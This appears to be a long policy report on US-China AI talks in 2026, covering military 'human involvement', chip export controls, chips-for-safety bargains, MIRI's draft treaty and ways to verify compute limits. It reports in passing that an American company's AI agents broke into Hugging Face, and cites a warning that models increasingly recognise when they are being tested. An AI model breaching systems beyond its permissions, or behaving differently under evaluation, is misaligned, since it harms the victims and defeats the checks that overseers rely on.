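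The next day Trump went further, telling reporters at the White House that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

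These remarks are consistent if "globalist" is the important word in the APEC speech. Trump has objected most strongly to rules made at the UN, and a guardrail that two presidents agree on is not global regulation. But he also ruled out anything that would control or stifle the technology, so he could accept only fairly light guardrails.

KJZZ describes the announcement as a new move for Trump. It did depart from his position in September, when he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the guardrail. But in May, on his way home from Beijing, he had already said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. In November he returned to that idea and sounded more certain about it.

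His wording changed, but there is little sign that his policy did. On the same Friday, Bessent told CNBC that American AI companies had to keep their "substantial lead" because they were "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). Anyone who holds that view will want to avoid a slowdown that lets China catch up. The view also treats the danger as foreign, although an American company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July and a Chinese model helped Hugging Face defend itself.

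The joint guardrails may also apply only to military AI. The Korea Times describes the understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced the same day, as an agreement on "certain guardrails". If Trump was referring only to that understanding, his announcement does not cover how companies train or release models.

Trump had reasons to sound more cautious in November than in September. A growing number of technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead also gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very,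 very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump's remark that AI "may be too super" could turn out to matter more than the word "guardrails". In September he called the threat of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and if he has started to worry, a real limit becomes easier to imagine. But one joke-like sentence at a press conference is weak evidence that he has, particularly since he had promised APEC's leaders the opposite of regulation a day or two before.

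### What it would mean to keep humans involved

Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. During the interview, he described it in three ways that differ in meaning.

Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this covers everything from a missile strike to an order for spare parts. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves out minor ones. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he later said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version covers only the start of an operation, so an army could comply with it and still let machines make every later decision.

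Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would be sufficient, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. There are at least four possible answers:

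| What "involved" could mean | What the person does | What the AI could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the operation | Decides that an attack should begin | Choose the targets, the weapons and the timing |
| Approving a plan | Accepts or changes a list of targets | Carry out the attacks on the list |
| Supervising | Watches the system and can stop it | Select and attack targets until someone intervenes |
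| Approving each strike | Confirms every use of force | Find targets and recommend attacks |

Even the strictest of these gives a person real control only if they have enough time and information. If an AI system proposes 600 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has six seconds for each. That is barely enough time to look at a picture, let alone notice that a supposed missile launcher is a lorry, so the machine is making most of the decisions even though a human is involved in every one.

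Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He supports the understanding, but warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make. Such limits are hard to keep because an army that waits for a person to confirm each strike may lose to one that doesn't, which gives each side a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

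The word "major" has similar problems. If it refers to the number of troops or weapons, a single drone that kills a head of state would be a minor action, although it could start a war. If it refers to consequences, the two armies would have to judge an action before they knew its effects. The definition would also have to account for defence. Ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would often react too slowly. Both navies would dislike a rule that forbade this, but an exception for defence would need to define where defence ends.

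The understanding is broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there is much less evidence for it. Both governments published the Lima statement in the same words. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is an American official's description of what the two presidents said to each other, and a Chinese text that is consistent with that description but does not confirm it.

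The Lima promise was also easier to keep, because a country that broke it would mainly endanger itself, whereas a country that secretly let AI run a conventional battle might win it. The wider understanding would therefore need more checking, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a human made a given decision.

The understanding may not require either country's military to change anything. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase almost as vague as Bessent's. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, American diplomats in Geneva opposed talks on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons. This suggests that Washington saw the understanding as a statement of attitude rather than a rule that others could hold it to.

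Two regular meetings between the US and Chinese militaries could help define what the language on human control means in practice. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai during the week of the summit, according to Global Times. A treasury secretary cannot define human involvement for the officers at these meetings, who would have to apply any rule about it.

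Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three presidents. According to KJZZ, the meeting led only to an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, so getting it to join the Lima promise would be an obvious subject for those discussions.

### The missing report of the November dialogue

The September texts set the next exchange on AI for November. This exchange, between officials, was separate from the presidents' conversation, and by 17 November neither government had announced a date for it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. Their teams had met online and in person to settle the agenda and participants.

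As of 4 December, no public report showed that the talks had taken place. They may have happened without being reported. The Chinese commerce ministry took about four days to mention the first round, held on 19 and 20 September, and officials may have had reasons to keep a second round quiet for a week. The two sides may also have postponed the talks. United Daily News describes the original commitment as a meeting in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December.

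A delay is plausible because a trade dispute can easily affect the talks. Officials were preparing them within the framework for trade negotiations, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and a dispute was under way. Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened its chip restrictions, limiting the computing power that Chinese developers could rent. Mint reports that Bessent's Treasury had directed and helped write the new rule. Bessent was at the same time asking Beijing for openness about AI incidents.

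On 1 December China's commerce ministry said that such measures departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached, according to United Daily News. The ministry also objected to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investment firms over alleged theft of trade secrets. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). China did not withdraw from the dialogue in any of these reported statements, but if the officials did meet on 27 November, the meeting did not noticeably improve the tone.

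### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. As hosts, the Americans have a good deal of control over the agenda. In *Finale in Miami* (2026), Lars Brozus of the German think tank SWP describes the US presidency of the G20 as disruptive. The members look unlikely to agree on a joint text on AI, because Trump is hostile to global rules and the group usually decides by consensus.

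The two presidents could take smaller steps by themselves. They could name the offices at each end of the incident channel, set a new date for the officials' talks if the November round didn't happen, or publish Bessent's sentence about major military operations in English and Chinese, as Biden and Xi did with their sentence on nuclear weapons. Publishing it would be easy if both leaders had agreed to it. If Beijing refused, Bessent had probably claimed more than Xi accepted, much as the White House did in September over the name "super intelligence".

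## What each government would want in exchange

The promises Trump and Xi made to each other in 2026 required little of either country. A limit on training frontier models would require much more, and each would want something in return. Washington mainly wants to stay ahead, and Beijing wants the chips that would help it catch up.

### What Washington wants

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, insists that American companies keep a substantial lead. Trump has refused to share their advances. Neither man could easily defend an agreement that visibly helped China close the gap.

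Bessent also wants to keep AI models that are powerful hacking tools away from criminals and terrorists. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, and only Beijing can make them withhold such tools. A promise to do that may be the most valuable thing China has to offer.

American companies and their investors would want protection too. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The companies buying these chips expect to earn their money back from more capable models, and a cap on training would put those earnings at risk. Selling more chips to China would hardly make up for it, since licensed data-centre chips for Chinese customers brought in $2.4 billion that quarter, about 2% of the total.

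### What Beijing wants

China's delegates pressed for relief from export controls in Geneva in 2024, and Xi asked for it again in September 2026. Beijing also wants Washington to treat it as an equal. *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線* describes the two countries as joint front-runners at the same stage of development. Its author, Li Yan, directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the Beijing think tank that warned in May about losing control of AI. The description is generous to China, whose best models are about half a year behind America's, but it suggests Beijing would reject any agreement that openly kept it in second place.

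Room to develop AI also matters to China. Li accepts competition as long as both countries limit military uses, keep crisis channels open, and compete by innovating rather than by cutting off each other's supplies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University worries that Washington will use safety as a pretext for restrictions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her view that AI security shouldn't become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

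Beijing would also want to keep control of its own companies. It already decides how many American chips they may import and for what purpose, so it could probably impose a training limit at home faster than Washington could. Foreign inspectors or American-designed tests would give a rival some of that control.

Chinese organisations might also value access to American models for defending their networks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries but includes none from China. Anthropic could withdraw such access at any time, which makes it a safer concession than chips. But MacCarthy and Schonander also quote the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls offering it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

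### Liu Chong's graded responses

An article by Liu Chong for CICIR proposes that the two countries start by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks, then match their responses to the seriousness of each risk instead of drawing fixed red lines. Liu wants American companies to disclose information first, and criticises Amodei, whose plan combines a slowdown with continued export controls.

Suppose testers find a new model can carry out part of a cyberattack. If the two governments had drawn a red line against AI hacking, they would have to argue about whether the model had crossed it. With graded responses, a partial ability might require only a notice to the other side, while a more complete one might delay the model's release. Graded responses suit a technology that improves bit by bit, and the first steps would require little of either government. But they also make evasion easier, because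 a government that wants its companies to continue can always call a risk moderate.

Other Chinese specialists are more favourable to red lines. Li thinks a multilateral framework could set them, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers them essential for AI in nuclear command systems.

Asking American companies to disclose information first makes some sense, since they are ahead and their agents caused the incidents that alarmed both governments. Washington would still see this as giving information to a competitor and getting nothing in return. It might agree to disclose incidents first, but probably not how American companies' models work.

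Li also writes that dialogue won't change the competitive basis of American strategy, and that practical cooperation depends partly on Washington giving up zero-sum thinking.

### The chips China may buy

The United States allows some sales of advanced chips to China. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. The main conditions, according to Financial Express, are that a company may ship China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government charges a 25% tariff. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line.

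On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released the licensing records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, which had wanted more than 3.4 million (WFTV, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100. If all the approved chips had reached China, they would have increased its computing power by about half.

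In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By early November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

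The sales figures also suggest that China has bought few H200s. CNA's prices imply that an H200 bought as part of a server cost very roughly $37,500 a year ago. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, around a tenth of the reported stockpile. Either most of the stockpile hasn't shown up in Nvidia's sales, or the sources overestimated it. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but didn't explain why.

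Beijing limits chip imports because it doesn't want to depend on American technology. In July its officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. The companies seem keener than the government to buy American chips. The unofficial price of an H200 server in China has tripled in a year, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow.

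More H200 licences would therefore be a weak offer. Beijing would probably value looser controls on chipmaking equipment more, because they would let China make better chips itself. Washington would find these much harder to grant, because it would permanently lose influence over China's chip supply.

### Renting chips abroad

The Commerce Department's new rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

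The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A developer with that many chips would need about a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. The developer could not avoid the limit by splitting its work between several centres, because the rule counts centres that share workloads as one.

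The rule also applies when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it can also cover chips a foreign data centre installed before it started serving Chinese customers on this scale. Centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

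The rule may be open to challenge in court. The Commerce Department used to say that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress hasn't passed. If a court struck the rule down, the United States could no longer trade it away in negotiations with China.

### Disagreements in Washington

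American officials disagree about chips. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with the new rule, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of the disagreement.

Two days earlier, Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department on CNBC. He said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, on an export control list, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. He also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).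 But Trump had allowed sales of the H200, a better chip, in December 2025. On 20 November, with the H200 licensing rule unchanged, Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The same day, Trump said he had not lost confidence in his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

A Chinese negotiator would struggle to tell which of these positions would last. Bessent would also have to offer Beijing relief from controls that his department helped write.

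Congress would make any relief harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China, which China denies. Two senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, then demanded that Lutnick preserve his records on Nvidia exports. Republican senator John Kennedy wants him to explain the approvals under oath, and Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but that may not change much because there are critics in both parties.

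Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. His criticism is a little unfair to the Commerce Department, because three of the four companies, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were not on the Pentagon's list when officials approved their licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent was on the list, and its 150,000 chips made up about 17% of all the approved chips.

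### Chips for safety

The most discussed exchange is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The best argument for it is that a slowdown would require China to stop trying to catch up, and the United States has little else to offer that China wants as much as advanced chips. The RAND model of the race supports this argument, because giving the loser a larger share of the benefits weakens its reason to race.

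Chip sales might also serve American interests. In January Kessler defended licensed H200 sales by saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who rely on American chips have more to lose if Washington later cuts them off.

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He would rely instead on common interest, arguing that both countries should want to manage the most extreme risks because China will soon have models as dangerous as the best American ones and has begun to invest in safety. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose trading chips for limits on China's open models, and McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks.

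Singer's argument is persuasive for testing, since China has its own reasons to find out whether a model can help terrorists. It is less persuasive for a slowdown, because Chinese leaders may accept that AI is dangerous and still see little benefit in slowing down while they are behind.

A more practical problem is that Washington can't take back chips it has delivered if Beijing later drops its commitment. If the United States sent 880,000 chips at once, China could break its promise the next day and keep them all. Washington could instead send 110,000 every three months, each time only after confirming that China had kept its word. If China cheated after two deliveries, it would have 220,000. The arrangement would depend on reliable checks, and after the last delivery Washington would have nothing left to withhold unless China wanted the next generation of chips.

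Rented computing power is easier to take back than exported chips. Washington could license data centres abroad to serve Chinese companies, and revoke the licences if China broke the agreement. China would keep any models it had already trained, but it couldn't use those data centres to train more.

Beijing has a similar problem. Within a year the United States allowed H200 sales and approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and then Nvidia stopped shipping them. If the Chinese government relied on American chips and neglected its own chipmakers, it could end up without enough chips from either source.

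### Four possible packages

An agreement could combine these interests in at least four ways.

| Package | The United States | China | Who could block it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Gains warnings about Chinese models; gives up some secrecy | Gains warnings and equal treatment; gives up some secrecy | Security agencies in both countries; Congress, by refusing funds |
| Common safety tests | Gains some assurance about Chinese open models; gives up sole control of its testing standards | Gains a say in the standards; gives up some freedom to publish models | Developers in both countries; Congress, if the tests need a law |
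| Matched limits on training | Gains time for safety work; gives up speed and some return on investment | Gains a slower rival; gives up speed | American investors and Congress; Chinese industrial planners and the army |
| Matched limits plus chip relief | Gains a better chance of Chinese consent; gives up speed and some control over chips | Gains computing power; gives up speed and some self-reliance | Critics of China in both parties in Congress; Chinese chipmakers and their official supporters |

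MacCarthy and Schonander favour exchanging information only, with neither side making its conduct depend on the other's. Congress could restrict even this kind of AI dialogue, as it has done with NASA, which since 2011 has needed special clearance to use its funds to cooperate directly with China.

Singer would go a little further and have the two countries compare how they test for extreme risks. He would keep some things secret, including the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data and specialist knowledge about biology. Shared tests would help with Bessent's concern about hacking only if China also agreed to hold back models that failed them.

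According to MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire has suggested limits on both sides, including "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", which they think is too much to expect from the talks. The two governments could also seriously disagree about what counts as "matched" limits. Suppose the largest American training run uses eight units of compute and the largest Chinese one uses four. If both countries accept a cap of eight, China can catch up. If each may only double its largest run every year, the United States can keep its largest run twice the size of China's. Beijing could call the shared cap matched, and Washington could say the same of the growth limit. Each country would also need a way to bind its companies, which in the United States would probably require a law.

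Offering China more chips might persuade it to accept an arrangement that kept the United States ahead. If the limit held, this would hurt the United States less than it seems, because China could use the extra chips to run models but not to train larger ones. But if the limit collapsed, China would resume the race with more computing power than before. Congress would therefore have to trust the limit before it agreed to the chips, and its recent treatment of Lutnick suggests it would be hard to convince.

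## Designs for an agreement to slow AI, and how compliance could be checked

An agreement that limited training would need exact rules and a way to check compliance. The most complete public draft comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out as a treaty with 15 articles. They admit that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and offer it as a goal to work towards.

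### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the limits are low.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
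| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal under the proposed ceiling. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Companies could keep running their existing models, and regulators could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The limits would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

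Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register of these chips' type, quantity and location within 120 days and update it every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and destroy broken ones only under supervision. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect registering the smallest clusters to continue into the second year.

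An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and each would have a veto. If the Council suspected a secret site, it could order a "challenge inspection", and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could each block inspections of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

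The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

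These penalties might work against a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its AI industry when leaving a treaty, or China accepting an air strike on a data centre without retaliating. If either of them cheated, the realistic penalty would be that the other started training again.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their rules would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once. One of their assumptions has since weakened. They allowed companies to keep running existing models because those models did not seem able to advance AI research much, but Amodei now says that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. If he is right, inspectors would have to monitor what companies use their models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting when a company trains a new model.

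### From operations to chips and days

A limit of 10^24 operations means little to an inspector until someone converts it into chips and days. At about 40% of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The calculation is:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would therefore take 29 days, and 16 chips would take nearly five years. The table gives the times for other clusters and Scher and colleagues' rough view of how easily governments could find each one.

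| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Could governments find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | Nearly 5 years | 50 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | Probably |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with less precise arithmetic and chips running at half their theoretical speed, and estimate that 16 chips would take two years. By either estimate, someone who stayed within the 16-chip allowance would need at least two years to break the main limit.

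Sites with 100 to 1,000 chips are harder cases. They might escape notice, and the larger ones could reach 10^24 in a month or two. A limit of 10^25 would be easier to check because a cheat would need a bigger site or much more time. But it would allow more capable models, so governments would have to choose between a strict limit and one they could enforce with more confidence.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

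Better algorithms make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If this continued, a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would produce a model that takes 27 times as many operations to train today, or 2.7 × 10^25. A developer could obey MIRI's limit and still train a model that would exceed the Sanders-Casar threshold if it were trained today.

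To keep AI ability constant, governments would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations after three years, which sixteen chips could reach in 67 days. After five years, a single H100 could reach the limit in four months, so inspectors would have to track individual chips.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

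MIRI's draft bans research for this reason. If a ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the limit would still weaken, but only by a factor of 3.4 in three years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably impossible. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while societies prepare defences against them.

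### Milder rules, and deterrence by sabotage

An agreement could begin with smaller commitments. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the US and Chinese presidents would start by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later, each government would give the other a confidential yearly report on its most consequential AI systems and the locations of its data centres, along with advance notice of very large training runs. The two governments would negotiate limits only after these steps.

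Advance notice of large training runs would not slow anyone down, but it would require the US and Chinese governments to agree on what counts as a large run and how to measure it. They would need to settle both questions before any limit could work.

Baker and colleagues give another example of a milder rule. A developer would have to test whether a new frontier model makes it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and could not deploy it widely until it had dealt with any unmanageable risk. This would restrict dangerous models without capping the size of every training run. But testing comes after training, when someone could already steal the model. The rule also depends on tests, and the UN's scientific panel warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

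*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of promises to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

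This approach is attractive because it needs no signed agreement. If each government expects the other to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, neither gains much from racing. But each still has to find out what the other is doing. Without agreed limits, it has to guess when ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. Such a bid is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because a training run that would alarm a rival may look much like the one before it.

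MIRI's draft also ultimately allows sabotage, but it would define the violation first. A government accused of breaking the agreement would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. This procedure would make deterrence safer, even between governments that expected it to fail sometimes.

The United States might also try to manage without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security around US models preserve the American lead. But Chinese developers are already only about half a year behind.

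### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research on verification and interviewed 18 experts. They divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm: companies did the work they declared, the declared work followed the rules, known data centres did no other large-scale work, and nobody has a large hidden data centre. A government could cheat on any one of these, so the system would be only about as reliable as its weakest check.

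The main methods differ in what they can find, what secrets they put at risk and how ready they are.

| Method | What it could detect | Secrets at risk | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to destruction | Chips that go missing and could supply a secret site | Customers and data-centre locations | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Security features inside chips | False claims about what a chip has run | Models, data and code, if someone breaks the security | Partly, but not reliably against a state |
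| Monitors on network cables | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Data passing between chips | No, the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and heat sensors | Heavy undeclared use of known chips | How busy a site is and what kind of work it does | Still in testing |
| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips and tampering | Layout, equipment and security arrangements | Yes, if the host government cooperates |
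| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | Unrelated state secrets, and the spies' own methods | Yes, with uncertain reliability |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Whatever staff know, unless the questions are narrow | Yes, with uncertain reliability |

The least technical way to track chips is to follow them through the supply chain. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips against a register. This works best if tracking starts at the factory, which is realistic because few companies make advanced chips and their memory.

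Security features inside a chip could sign a record of each job it runs, so that inspectors could confirm which code and data had produced a model without seeing either. Britain's AI Security Institute has used related technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone, and a government with unlimited access to its own chips would have plenty of time to look for more. Scher and colleagues expect robust features to take two to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues note that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

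Network monitoring relies on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model than when they run one. Governments could even require cables too slow for training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the traffic in and out of a data centre. Inspectors would record when each piece of data passed, and its hash, a short code calculated from the data. If they later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. The method could reveal undeclared work, but it would not show whether the declared work was allowed.

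To check that declared work really happened, inspectors could rerun random pieces of it on computers they trust. Suppose a company has falsified 5% of its records. If inspectors rerun 50 pieces, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one that was falsified. If only 0.1% of the records are false, the chance falls to about 5%, so sampling is much better at catching widespread falsification than rare falsification. The same calculation can also give slightly different results each time, which a cheat could exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to prevent this by making results match exactly.

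Power sensors can monitor a chip without anyone looking inside it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, ran finished ones and did unrelated work. In some recordings, the chip trained a model while it was supposedly only serving users, as a company might do to cheat. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies ways to recognise work from physical signals. But a data centre with thousands of chips is much harder to monitor than one chip in a test, and its owner can adjust the work to fool the sensors.

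Human inspectors can count chips and look for tampering, but they can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. Scher and colleagues still want them continuously on site until the technology matures. American nuclear regulators already keep two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job in AI companies.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. Satellites can spot the electrical substations and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 chips, and spies or intercepted messages might reveal what happens inside. But a government may be unable to prove a violation without exposing its source, and countries with weaker agencies would have to trust the United States or China.

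Whistleblowers are useful because building large models takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a secret project could use a smaller and more loyal team, and AI may soon do much of the work. China would also probably learn more about the United States from whistleblowers than the United States would learn about China, because American engineers who speak out have much better legal protection.

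Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft and 400 times the level at which its monitoring begins. The methods therefore suit a limit of around 10^25 better than MIRI's. Whichever limit is chosen, someone should test the methods before a government relies on them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which experts try to evade the checks.

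### How likely detection has to be

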